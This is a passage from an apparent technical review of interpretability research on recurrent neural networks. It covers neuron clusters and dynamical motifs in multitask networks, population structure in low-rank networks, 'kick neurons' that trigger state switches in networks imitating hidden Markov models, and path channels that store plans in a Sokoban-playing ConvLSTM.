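The weights suggest that the network ignores irrelevant evidence partly by switching off the neurons that process it. Modality 1 has strong connections to the context-1 neurons but not to the context-2 neurons. Each of these groups excites itself and the shared neurons, and inhibits the other group. The rule input for context 2 has strong negative weights to the context-1 neurons, so it silences them when modality 1 is irrelevant. The separation is incomplete, however, because the shared neurons also receive direct input from both modalities.

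Activations, lesions and weights all support the same explanation, as they do for the number neurons in the English LSTM. Here the explanation is about groups of neurons, and the lesions don't show how much any single neuron in a group matters.

### The activation function and the order of training

To see what produces the clusters, the researchers trained 256 networks, one for every combination of four activation functions, two designs (a plain recurrent network and a GRU), two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of penalty on the weights and four strengths of penalty on the activations. The activation functions were Softplus, ReLU, Tanh and ReTanh, which is tanh with its negative values replaced by zero.

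The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30 and depended most on the activation function. More than 80% of the networks with Softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with Tanh or ReTanh had two. Two was the smallest number that k-means could return, so these networks may have had no real clusters.

These percentages cover only networks that reached at least 90% on every task, and no plain recurrent network with Tanh or ReTanh did. All the evidence about those two functions therefore comes from GRUs. The use of GRUs doesn't account for the result, since GRUs and plain networks with Softplus or ReLU had similar numbers of clusters. But nobody knows how a plain Tanh network that learned all 20 tasks would divide its neurons.

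Softplus and ReLU can grow without limit, while Tanh and ReTanh level off at 1. The researchers suspected that this difference mattered but could not explain why.

They also tested whether the groups depended on individual neurons. They multiplied the hidden states by a random rotation matrix, which preserves all distances and angles between states, and recalculated the fractional task variances for the new axes, each a mixture of neurons. The distributions clearly changed, so the separation between tasks depends partly on the neurons' own axes. This matches what Godfrey and colleagues found when they rotated the ReLU layers of image classifiers.

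Neither the tasks nor a ReLU guarantees separate groups, because training order also has an effect. In another experiment, ReLU networks learned easier versions of some of the tasks one after another, with a penalty for changing weights that had been important for earlier tasks. For the two context-dependent decisions, most neurons now scored near the middle, with only small peaks at the ends. Scores for neurons recorded in the frontal eye field of monkeys that had learned similar tasks also had one broad peak. Protecting old weights apparently makes a network use the same neurons for new tasks.

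The tasks can also combine in a way that doesn't depend on clusters. The difference between the average hidden states for Go and delayed Go was similar to the difference between those for Anti and delayed Anti, as if both differences represented "add a memory". When the researchers set the rule inputs to Anti + (delayed Go − Go), the network performed delayed Anti well. This failed for the matching tasks. Vectors add and subtract the same way on any axes, so a network could have this structure even if every neuron took part in every task.

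### What the clusters compute

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated why lesions to clusters have such selective effects. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and represented each stimulus as two numbers, A sin θ and A cos θ, where θ is its direction and A its strength.

Apart from noise, the inputs in these tasks are constant within each period of a trial. During the memory period, for example, the rule and fixation inputs are on and the stimulus is off. The network therefore follows the same update rule throughout a period, and that update rule has its own fixed points. Some are attractors, like the points on the line that stored sentiment. Others are unstable, and the state moves away from them in at least one direction, which is useful for making a choice.

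Driscoll and colleagues call the movement around a set of fixed points a dynamical motif when it carries out a particular operation. One task, MemoryPro, shows how this works. The network sees a direction, remembers it through a delay and then responds in the same direction:

1. Before the stimulus, the hidden state settles at a central fixed point.
2. The stimulus moves it away from the centre, to a place that depends on the direction.
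3. When the stimulus disappears, the state settles on a ring of fixed points called a ring attractor. Its position around the ring stores the direction.
4. When the fixation input switches off, the ring tilts. Until then it lay in directions that the readout weights ignore, and now the readout can detect the position.

To check whether the rings in steps 3 and 4 are the same structure, the researchers gave the network inputs between those of the memory and response periods, (1 − α) x_memory + α x_response, and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A ring was present throughout and moved smoothly from one position to the other.

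A network that also learned MemoryAnti, in which the response goes the opposite way, used the same ring for both tasks. During the stimulus, the two rules sent the network's state to different fixed points, and from there it moved to the ring position for the required response. Tasks that depended only on which half of the circle a stimulus belonged to shared a simpler memory, made of two separate attractors. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs across tasks, so sharing is not just a way to save neurons.

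A smooth change between inputs is good evidence that two tasks use the same motif. A break in the change is weaker evidence that they use different motifs, because another path between the same two inputs might have been smooth.

Next, Driscoll and colleagues calculated a separate variance for each period of each task and grouped the neurons of a 128-neuron Softplus network by their involvement in these periods. They made six lesions, to the neurons involved in delayed responses, Anti stimuli, each of the two modalities, memory for categories and memory for continuous directions.

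Lesioning a cluster of neurons impaired the tasks that used the corresponding motif. Lesioning the delayed-response neurons harmed only tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points in the stimulus periods of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti barely moved, but in the response period the ring no longer tilted far enough to affect the readout, so the network stored the direction but could not output it. Lesioning the Anti neurons disrupted the Anti tasks but left the fixed points of MemoryPro nearly unchanged.

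This is more informative than a fall in accuracy because it shows which step of the computation fails. It also partly answers the objection that ablation just pushes a network into an abnormal state, since general disruption should have moved the fixed points in the other periods too. But the match between clusters and motifs is only approximate. The number of clusters depends on where the researchers cut a tree of similarities, and for the two memory lesions they removed two neighbouring clusters together.

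The way networks learn new tasks is further evidence that motifs are reusable parts. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on only two tasks, one that required responding opposite to a visible stimulus and another that required remembering a direction. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti, a task that requires both operations. These networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not practised responding in the opposite direction learned it more slowly and less reliably.

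### Modular computation without modular neurons

In networks with the tanh activation function, most neurons took part in many task periods, and there were no longer clear blocks of specialised neurons. Yet the similarities between task periods had much the same pattern as in the other networks. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these don't correspond to single neurons.

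Their explanation is that if two motifs would interfere with each other, the network does better to put them in perpendicular directions. Whether this requires separate neurons depends on whether activations can be negative. Suppose one motif moves the activations of two neurons along the direction (1, 1) and another moves them along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, even though both motifs use both neurons.

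Now suppose that all activations are zero or above. For two patterns a and b to be perpendicular,

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0.

None of the terms can be negative, so each must be zero, which means no neuron can be active in both of two perpendicular patterns. A network could avoid this by keeping its neurons' baseline activity high and letting them vary above and below it, but Driscoll and colleagues discouraged that solution by penalising high activity during training.

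If the two motifs' signals are p and q, the neurons in the tanh example hold p + q and p − q, like the mixed neurons in the linear network described earlier. Silencing either neuron corrupts both signals. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead leaves the neurons holding q and −q, which preserves the second signal. An ablation therefore has to target directions to reveal that the computation has two separable parts.

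All six lesions were made in a Softplus network, so the evidence for hidden modules in tanh networks comes only from their activity and fixed points. The natural test would be to lesion the corresponding directions in a tanh network.

Results also differ for ReTanh, which can't be negative but does level off. In the 20-task experiments, ReTanh networks behaved like Tanh networks and mostly had two clusters. In the 15-task experiments, networks with non-negative activation functions, including ReTanh, had many neurons with little involvement in most task periods, and only the Tanh networks did not. The first result suggests that levelling off prevents specialisation, while the second suggests that negative values prevent it.

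One experiment counted clusters based on whole tasks, while the other counted the entries in a table of neurons and task periods that were below 15% of the maximum. The penalty on activity might also have contributed, but varying such a penalty made little difference to the number of clusters in the 20-task networks. The argument about perpendicular patterns explains why non-negative networks could favour separate neurons, but not why the ReTanh networks in the earlier experiments so rarely formed clusters.

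Researchers have tested a modular explanation of mixed neurons by intervening on recurrent networks trained on at least one task, context-dependent decision-making. They fitted a small circuit to the networks' activity, in which each of a few variables could be spread over many neurons. In the fitted circuit, the context inhibited the representation of irrelevant stimuli. When the researchers changed the networks' activity and weights in the patterns that corresponded to parts of the circuit, the networks' choices changed as the circuit predicted. A description in terms of a few interacting parts can therefore be causally accurate even if the parts aren't individual neurons.

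Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, trained networks on 12 tasks similar to those above, using neurons that communicate in brief pulses instead of continuous values. They describe clusters specialised for particular tasks and clusters with mixed selectivity in the same network.

### Which tasks need separate populations

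Finding clusters in a trained network doesn't prove that the task required them, since a different network might do just as well without any. In work published in 2022, researchers addressed this by using networks simple enough that they could replace all the neurons with randomly drawn ones.

The simplest of these networks have recurrent weights of rank one, which means that W is the product of two lists of numbers, m and n, with one entry in each list per neuron:

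W(i, j) = m(i) n(j).

The list n determines how much each neuron contributes to a single weighted sum, and m determines how strongly that sum affects each neuron. However many neurons there are, they influence one another only through this sum. The network has one internal variable, κ, and *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* gives the total inputs to the neurons as

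x(t) = κ(t) m + v₁(t) I₁ + v₂(t) I₂ + …,

where each v is a smoothed external input and each I lists the neurons' weights from that input. A rank-two network has two internal variables, and so on. The rank sets how many variables the network can use, while the number of distinct populations limits what it can do with them.

A neuron in a rank-one network is fully described by its entries in m, n and the input lists. If there are four lists in total, each neuron is a point in a four-dimensional space, and the whole network is a cloud of points. The researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to the cloud, drew new neurons from it at random, and tested whether the new network could perform the task. If it could, the task did not depend on having more than one population of neurons. If it couldn't, they fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, which allows two populations with different typical connections.

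| Task | Internal variables | Populations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the direction of noisy motion | 1 | 1 |
| Compare two values separated by a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Decide using only the evidence relevant to the context | 1 | 2 |
| Report whether two items separated by a delay are the same | 2 | 2 |

Networks needed a second population because a task required flexibility, not because it was difficult or required memory. Comparing two values across a delay requires an extra internal variable, but one random population can supply it. In the context-dependent task, the network must use the same evidence in some contexts and ignore it in others. Higher-rank networks for this task still needed a second population, even when the researchers retrained the single distribution to work as well as possible.

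The reason is that the activation function affects a neuron's sensitivity. A neuron's gain is the slope of its activation function at its current input, or how much its activation changes when the input changes a little. For tanh, the slope is 1 at an input of zero but only 0.07 at 2 or −2.

Suppose population 1 passes evidence A to the internal variable and population 2 passes evidence B. Leaving out the recurrent terms, the variable accumulates

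g₁ A + g₂ B,

where g₁ and g₂ are the populations' average gains. In context A, a cue pushes the total inputs of population 2 out to about 2 or −2. Its gain drops to 0.07, that of population 1 stays near 1, and B counts for only 7% as much as A. In context B, the cue pushes population 1 out instead. With a single Gaussian population, both kinds of evidence have the same average gain, and the sum is g(A + B). The cue can then make the network more or less sensitive overall, but it can't change the importance of A relative to B.

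The cue changes which existing connections have an effect, without carrying evidence or changing the weights. The rule inputs in the 20-task network did roughly the same thing when they silenced neurons for the irrelevant modality. The mechanism was more elaborate in the item-matching task, where one item lowered the gain of one population, which changed how the two internal variables affected each other.

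Rank affects how a network can select evidence. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* distinguishes two ways of doing this. A network can change how strongly it represents a stimulus, or it can change which patterns of activity its recurrent connections pick out and accumulate. Rank-one networks can only do the first, and the second requires additional dimensions.

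Inactivation tests also distinguished neurons that only respond to the context from neurons that use it. In one control experiment, the researchers made the context cues five times stronger in a multisensory decision task that a single population can perform. The stronger cues pushed some neurons onto the flatter part of their activation function, and these neurons developed mixed selectivity for context and stimulus. But inactivating the neurons most selective for context harmed performance about as much as inactivating random neurons. In the context-dependent task, that selectivity did have a function, although the two networks could look alike in recordings of activity alone.

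The number of populations can also vary for the same task. With other training settings, one network solved the context-dependent task with three working populations and a fourth whose neurons weren't involved. The test is harder to interpret for ordinary networks, whose rank isn't restricted. When their random starting weights are large, training adapts to those particular weights. Drawing new neurons destroys the match, so performance can fall even if the task needs no separate populations.

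### Many tasks in fully mixed neurons

A mathematical model published in 2026 explores the opposite extreme, in which every neuron takes part in every task. Its recurrent weights are a sum of low-rank matrices, one per task:

W = D₁W₁ + D₂W₂ + … + D_P W_P.

Each matrix W_μ produces the activity for one task, and the number D_μ sets its strength. All the neurons' entries come from the same kind of Gaussian distribution, independently for each task, so there are no separate populations. In a large network, different tasks use almost perpendicular directions, but this may not be enough to keep the tasks apart.

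Tasks combined in one network can affect each other because they share the neurons' gain. In one example, a network combined a task that produces a steady oscillation with one that holds either of two stable states. Each task worked alone, but when the network ran both, the oscillation grew and the memory of the stable state faded.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a task's activity sustains itself when its strength multiplied by the average gain is at least 1, and that two tasks have strengths of 2 and 1.5. At the full gain of 1, activity for both tasks grows. As it grows, the neurons move towards the flat part of their activation function and the gain falls. The stronger task's activity stops growing when the gain reaches 0.5, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. At that gain, the weaker task's activity dies out, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is below 1. Perpendicular directions keep one task's signal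 from being mistaken for another's, but the tasks can still compete in this way.

A small increase in the desired task's strength D_μ can switch the whole network to that task. An extra input along the task's directions cannot, because it changes the gain for all the tasks equally, just as a context cue does in a single population. When the number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of neurons, one task's contribution to a weight is smaller than the whole weight by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of neurons. In a network of 10,000 neurons, that contribution is about a hundredth of the weight, so a modest change in D_μ hardly alters any individual weight.

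If there are too many tasks relative to the number of neurons, and no task is strong enough to dominate, the small overlaps between tasks add up and the activity becomes chaotic. Raising one task's strength enough makes the network perform that task. Just above the strength needed, individual neurons still fluctuate irregularly, but the task's internal variables follow smooth paths because each is a weighted sum over many neurons, whose fluctuations average out. Recordings of a few neurons would therefore show mostly noise even when the network was performing the task reliably.

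When one task dominates in the model, it explains far more of some neurons' activity than of others', although all the neurons come from the same distribution. The neurons whose activity it explains most would look specialised for the task, but they are only the extreme end of a continuous range.

Unlike the other networks here, this one did not learn its weights, and its tasks have no operations in common that would favour shared clusters. Because its neurons are mixed, at most one task can remain dominant after any initial activity has faded. Running several at once would require additional structure, such as populations whose gains can change separately.

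## Neurons that trigger switches between states

The multitask networks switched tasks when a rule input changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied networks that switch between states without such a cue, driven only by random input. In a network of 150 neurons, they traced the switches to the same six neurons using evidence from activations, weights and interventions.

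### A network driven by noise

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between a few hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. At each step it produces a visible symbol, chosen with probabilities that also depend on the state.

The simplest model Torre and colleagues used has two states and a 5% chance of switching between them at each step, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average. One state produces symbol 1 on 99% of steps, and the other produces symbol 3 on 99% of steps. Both produce symbol 2 on the remaining 1%.

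The network that learned to imitate this process is a plain ReLU network. At every step it receives 100 new random numbers with an average of zero. Its three outputs set the probabilities of the three symbols, and a random draw then picks one.

Because the target is random, there is no correct next symbol to train on. The researchers instead compared large batches of the network's sequences with batches from the hidden Markov model, measuring how closely the sequences in one batch could be paired with similar ones in the other. The trained networks matched their targets well on four measures: the distance between paired sequences, the frequency of each symbol, how often the symbol changed, and how often each symbol followed each of the others.

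When the researchers turned the noise off, the hidden state always settled at the same fixed point, so the network does not have a separate attractor for each state, with noise occasionally knocking it from one to the other. With the noise on, the hidden state travelled in one direction around a closed loop. The loop has two slow regions, each with its own most likely symbol, and fast passages between them. The loop was absent early in training and appeared at about the time of a second sharp drop in the training error, which suggests that it is how the network solved the task.

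Torre and colleagues divided the loop into zones by how many steps the network takes, on average, before its most likely symbol changes. They also started 30 runs from the same point with different noise. Runs from a slow region spread apart, and some left the region while others stayed. Runs from a fast passage stayed close together, so noise affects when a switch begins but has little effect once the switch is under way.

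| Zone | Average steps until the likeliest symbol changes | What happens to small disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Slow region | More than 8 | They shrink in nearly all directions |
| Kick zone, at the exit of a slow region | 2 to 8 | They grow in a few directions |
| Fast passage | Fewer than 2 | They barely alter the route |

The network may imitate the hidden Markov model less exactly than the four measures suggest. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, whereas the hidden Markov model's stays in a state vary widely in length. About 23% last five steps or fewer, and about 13% last more than 40. A process that switched exactly every 20 steps would have the same symbol frequencies, rate of change and pairs of successive symbols, so only the comparison of whole sequences could reveal the difference. The kick neurons may therefore be part of a mechanism that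 is closer to switching at roughly regular intervals than to switching at random.

### Six neurons near their threshold

To find out what starts a switch, Torre and colleagues looked at each neuron's total input before ReLU. Six neurons stood out because their input was strongly negative in a slow region, close to zero in the kick zone, and positive during the fast passage. The researchers call these kick neurons. They form two groups of three, each associated with one direction of switching.

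Noise has no effect on a ReLU neuron while its total input is far below zero. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the neuron's average input is −3, the noise lifts it above zero about once in a billion steps. If the average is −0.2, the input is above zero on about a third of steps, and the neuron's average output is about 0.12. Small amounts of noise can therefore activate a kick neuron at the exit of a slow region but not in the middle of it.

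This example also shows how noise that averages zero can push a network in one direction. ReLU removes the negative part of the variation and keeps the positive part. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) found that this asymmetry shifts the points where noisy networks settle. Networks trained with enough noise inside the activation function came to rely on the shift and performed worse without the noise.

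Torre and colleagues used a related idea as a second method for finding the important neurons. They estimated the part of the network's response that depends on the variance of the noise and doesn't average out, and the kick neurons were among those with the largest values. This method is only partly independent of the first, because it counts noise only where it reaches neurons whose input is below zero, and the first method had already used the activation profile to select neurons whose input stays below zero for long periods.

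A researcher who measured only the six neurons' selectivity could reasonably conclude that they record which of the two slow regions the network is in. Plots show that each triplet's activation is strongly negative in only one of these regions, becomes positive during the switch and stays positive in the region that follows. The neurons' activity rises sharply just before the switch, which favours the idea that they trigger it, but timing alone can't show that they cause it.

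### Connections that accumulate noise

The recurrent weights suggest how the triplets work. The neurons within a triplet excite one another, so when one becomes active, it helps activate the other two. The two triplets inhibit each other. This pattern doesn't depend on how the neurons are scaled, because rescaling them can't change the signs of the weights.

The researchers also found two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, which they call noise-integrating populations. Each population excites itself and one triplet, and inhibits the other population and the other triplet.

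Together, these connections suggest the following sequence:

1. The network is in a slow region, and the triplet that can end the stay is silent.
2. Random input gradually builds up in the population that excites this triplet. Self-excitation preserves part of what has built up, and the rival population weakens.
3. The triplet's total input rises towards zero, until a small random increase activates one or more of its neurons.
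4. The neurons in the triplet excite one another and inhibit the opposing triplet, and the network moves quickly to the other slow region.

The connections better explain how a switch starts than why the network later switches back. Suppose two populations each excite themselves with a weight of 0.6 and inhibit each other with a weight of 0.3. Without noise, and while both stay active, the difference between them is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it shrinks but never changes sign, and the stronger population stays ahead. Noise could put the weaker population ahead, but it alone wouldn't make the network go around its loop in a consistent direction.

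Inhibition from the kick neurons back to the population that excites them could complete the cycle. Torre and colleagues plot the weights from the populations to the kick neurons but not the weights in the other direction, so the published circuit may be missing this connection.

Networks can accumulate input without separate populations of neurons. Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep running totals of one or several signals and found that every neuron carried some information about all the totals. The separate populations in the switching network probably have more to do with controlling two opposite switches than with accumulating input.

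The weights are also weaker evidence because Torre and colleagues chose the six kick neurons by their activations and then looked at the connections among them, rather than identifying the neurons from the weights alone. Neurons that are active together are likely to excite one another, and neurons active at different times are likely to inhibit one another, whether or not they trigger switches. A comparison with other neurons active at the same times would show how unusual the triplets' connections are.

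### Silencing the neurons and their source of noise

The interventions provide the strongest evidence. Torre and colleagues started the network in each slow region and ran it for 60 steps, once normally and once with the kick neurons' activity multiplied by a factor. Both runs used the same random input, so a difference between them could not be due to chance. With a factor of 0, which silences the neurons, the network stayed in the region where it started. With a factor of 2, it switched but overshot the other slow region.

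Zero ablation is less likely than usual to push the network into an abnormal state here, because the triplet that ends a stay is already at zero for most of the stay. Silencing it changes nothing until a switch would begin. The network also remained in an ordinary slow region, which would not be expected from general damage. Doubling the neurons' activity is less natural because it can push them beyond their usual range, but the overshoot fits the proposed mechanism, in which a stronger kick moves the network further.

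The result also helps to show whether the triplet's activation profile reflects triggering the switch or maintaining the new region. If the triplet only maintained the new region, the network should still start moving towards it with the triplet silenced, then fall back, but the network never left its original region. The triplet might still do both. A simple test would be to silence it just after a switch and see whether the network stays in the new region.

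In a second set of interventions, the researchers left the kick neurons alone and changed the noise that reaches them through the corresponding population. Silencing the kick neurons shows that switches depend on them, but not whether these neurons respond to accumulated noise, their own random input or a steady signal from elsewhere. Removing the population's noise stopped the switches even though the kick neurons still worked, as expected if that noise activates the kick neurons. Doubling the noise caused the same kind of overshoot as doubling the kick neurons' activity.

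This makes it unlikely that the kick neurons' own random input is enough to start a switch. It doesn't quite prove that the populations add up random input over many steps, since removing that input also lowers their activity. Giving a population the same random inputs in a different order would test accumulation directly. A population that adds up its inputs but gradually loses the total should respond most strongly when the largest inputs come close together.

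As a control, Torre and colleagues applied the same changes to neurons outside the noise-integrating populations. The kick neurons still received their noise and the network still switched. This is a good control for the population experiments, but random groups of three neurons would be a closer match for the kick-neuron experiments, and the researchers don't report any.

They also counted certain pairs of eigenvalues that accompany the network's circular motion. Eigenvalues describe how small disturbances grow, shrink or rotate. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the populations' noise eliminated these pairs, while doubling either left their number unchanged. The kick neurons therefore seem to help keep the network moving around the loop, which would make sense if they send signals back to the populations.

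By this report's definition, the triplets are specialised as groups. They have a distinctive activation profile, and silencing them stops the switches while the network keeps producing the symbols of its current region. It is less certain whether each of the six neurons is specialised, because the experiments treat the kick neurons as groups. Since the neurons in a triplet have similar activations and excite one another, two of them might be able to start a switch without the third.

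### How often the circuit appears

Torre and colleagues trained 150 networks, kept only those that trained successfully, and focused their main analyses on six of them, one for each hidden Markov model. Most of the networks (144) imitated chains of two to five states, in which the process can move only to a neighbouring state. For each chain, the networks covered three network sizes, four input sizes and three random starting points. The remaining six of the 150 imitated either a model in which any of three states can follow any other or one with four states arranged in a ring.

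| Evidence | Hidden Markov models for which they show it |
|---|---|
| Slow regions, kick zones and fast passages | All six |
| Weights of the kick circuit | The four chains and the fully connected model |
| Silencing and doubling | The two-state chain |

The circuit appears in networks trained on different models, but it doesn't always correspond to the models' states. Networks that imitated chains of three, four or five states still had only two slow regions. They represented the finer differences between states by changing how the readout weights line up with the loop. Their kick neurons control movement between the two slow regions, so a neuron that triggers a switch in the network need not correspond to a single transition in the process the network imitates.

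The fully connected model's network was more modular. It had three slow regions, with a loop between each pair, and three groups of kick neurons. Each group excited itself and inhibited the other two. The same three groups appeared in the analysis of every loop, which suggests that the network reuses them. The evidence that it also reuses noise-integrating populations is weaker, because the researchers identified these populations separately for each loop. A neuron could therefore belong to different populations in different analyses.

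It is also unclear whether networks trained on the same model from different starting points develop the same circuit, because the published weight plots show only one network for each model. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 tanh neurons to switch between four rhythms in response to a brief cue. Fast rhythms depended mainly on a small group of neurons whose activations could change quickly, and these neurons were more strongly connected to one another than to the other neurons.

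The way the networks switched was less consistent, and varied between training runs even for the same pair of rhythms. Sometimes a different set of neurons became active. In other cases the same neurons stayed active, but their average activity shifted or their timing changed so that their contributions to one rhythm cancelled out. An equally detailed study of a single network would have found a real mechanism, but not necessarily the one most networks use.

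All of Torre and colleagues' networks also use ReLU, and kick neurons depend on its threshold. Networks with other activation functions may not have neurons that are so easy to single out. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ablated parts of networks trained on several tasks. They could disrupt either of two tasks and largely spare the other by removing separate groups of neurons in Softplus networks, but only by removing directions in tanh networks. A tanh network might therefore have a trigger for its switches but no kick neurons.

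## Channels that store plans in a Sokoban-playing network

### The game and the network

Sokoban is a puzzle game on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, for instance into a corner, can make a level impossible to solve. A good player works out a route for each box before pushing it.

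Planning programs usually contain a model of the game's rules and use it to simulate possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a recurrent network could learn to plan without one. Their network, called a DRC, has no simulator or search procedure. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it plays many levels and becomes more likely to make the moves that led to more reward. The best version solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, and it solved more levels when given extra time to process the board before its first move. Guez and colleagues took such behaviour as evidence of planning, but the behaviour doesn't show what happens inside the network.

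Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. The network received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, or 81.3% when it saw the starting position six extra times. It often walked in circles at the start of a level, and its plans improved faster during these detours than at other times.

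Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then examined this network's activations and weights to try to work out how it plans (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2026, first released in 2025 as *Interpreting learned search*).

### One kind of neuron at every square

The network converts the board into activations with an encoder, then passes these through three recurrent layers. The layers are ConvLSTMs, which have gates like an ordinary LSTM but arrange their neurons on a grid that matches the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

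Each layer has 32 channels. A channel is a sheet of 100 neurons, one for each square of the 10 × 10 board. Each neuron receives input from the 3 × 3 patch around its own square, and all 100 use the same weights, so they do the same calculation in different places. If one of them becomes active when a box is about to move right from its square, the others do the same for theirs. The hidden state therefore has 9,600 neurons but only 96 kinds, one for each channel.

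A channel is therefore more like a single LSTM neuron copied 100 times than like the clusters in the multitask networks, whose neurons became similar through training. The design guarantees that the neurons in a channel have the same function and encourages each to represent something near its own square. It doesn't assign any channel a direction such as "left", so finding a channel for left moves is evidence of what the network learned. Ablating a channel silences 100 neurons at once, so the damage isn't comparable to that from removing one neuron in a language model.

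### Reading the plan with probes

The first evidence of plans inside a DRC came from directions in the network's activation space rather than from individual channels. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC and fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to its activations. One probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off a given square, if at all. Another predicted from which side the player would next step onto the square.

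Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, but predicted these future moves far better than a probe given the board. Adding activations from the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In examples from the start of levels, the routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several routes often grew at once.

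To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the network pushed the box along the long route 56% to 81% of the time, and the player took it 90% to 99% of the time. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect 4% to 34% of the time.

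Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied the same kind of probe to two other recurrent Sokoban networks. A four-layer network had the more complete plan at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. Both solved levels about equally well, which fits the idea that a recurrent network can keep working on a plan while it acts.

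A probe's direction combines all 32 channels, so it doesn't show which of them hold the plan, or how the network builds it, which is harder to find out. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained network and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied. The agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings on average and did best on those from probing, but they missed that the plan grows from both ends.

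### Labelling the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels while the network played, guessed what each one represented and then tested the guesses. They could label 75 of the channels.

| Group | Channels | What activity at a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) | A box will move in this direction from here |
| Agent movement | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) | The player will move in this direction from here |
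| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Grid next action | 4 (1 per direction) | The player, who is here, will make this move next |
| Pooled next action | 4 (1 per direction) | The same next move, repeated across the board |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly that there is a target here, sometimes a box or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The researchers call the first three groups path channels. In some path channels, a strongly negative activation marks the move rather than a positive one, and many of the maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. Neither the sign nor the shift affects what a channel represents, because the weights applied to it can account for both.

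As a check, the researchers tried to reproduce each channel's activations from a weighted sum of 17 features, five describing the current board and 12 describing future moves. For the box-movement channels, the correlation between the reproduced and real activations averaged 0.66 with all 17 features, but 0.21 with only the five board features. These channels therefore reflect where boxes will go as well as where they are now.

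The corresponding figures were 0.48 and 0.23 for combined-path channels and 0.40 and 0.16 for unlabelled ones. So the unlabelled channels also contain information about future moves, and where to draw the line between them and the combined-path channels is partly a matter of judgement.

Plans for different boxes can overlap. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, a single set of four direction channels would contain contradictory instructions for that square. The network avoids this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover roughly steps 10 to 50. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction.

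In this example, a long-term channel stores "down" well in advance. Meanwhile, the short-term channel for "right" keeps a gate of the short-term "down" channel nearly closed at that square. Once the first box has moved, the gate opens and "down" passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

This memory works differently from the number neurons in language models, whose cells kept their content because the forget gates stayed near 1. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cells' content with its average at the start of every step, the network's performance fell by only 21%, and doing the same to the forget gates lowered it by less than 3%. Replacing the hidden state stopped the network from solving any level. The plan survives mainly because the channels keep regenerating it through their recurrent weights.

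### Following a plan across a small board

The recurrent weights in this network are grouped into 3 × 3 grids called kernels. Each kernel determines how one channel's activations around a square affect another channel, or the same one, at that square.

Some kernels extend paths in a straight line. If a box-down channel has a large weight from the square above, activity at one square spreads to the square below, which extends a path forward from a box. A large weight from the square below instead extends a path backward from a target. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.

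For example, suppose an open six-by-six room has columns a to f from left to right and rows 1 to 6 from top to bottom. A box is at b2 and a target is at e5. The player can push the box three squares down and then three to the right, or the other way round. The table shows a simplified version of how the plan develops, based on a similar choice between two routes that the researchers studied.

| Stage | "Push down" is active at | "Push right" is active at |
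|---|---|---|
| The encoder starts the paths | b2, b3, e3, e4 | b2, c2, c5, d5 |
| The kernels extend them | b2, b3, b4, e2, e3, e4 | b2, c2, d2, b5, c5, d5 |
| One route wins | b2, b3, b4 | b5, c5, d5 |
| The player pushes the box to b3 | b3, b4 | b5, c5, d5 |

The encoder first activates squares near the box in the directions the box could move, and squares near the target from which a push would bring a box closer. The kernels then lengthen these segments until they meet. Negative input from the encoder and the entity channels cancels any extension past the target or into walls.

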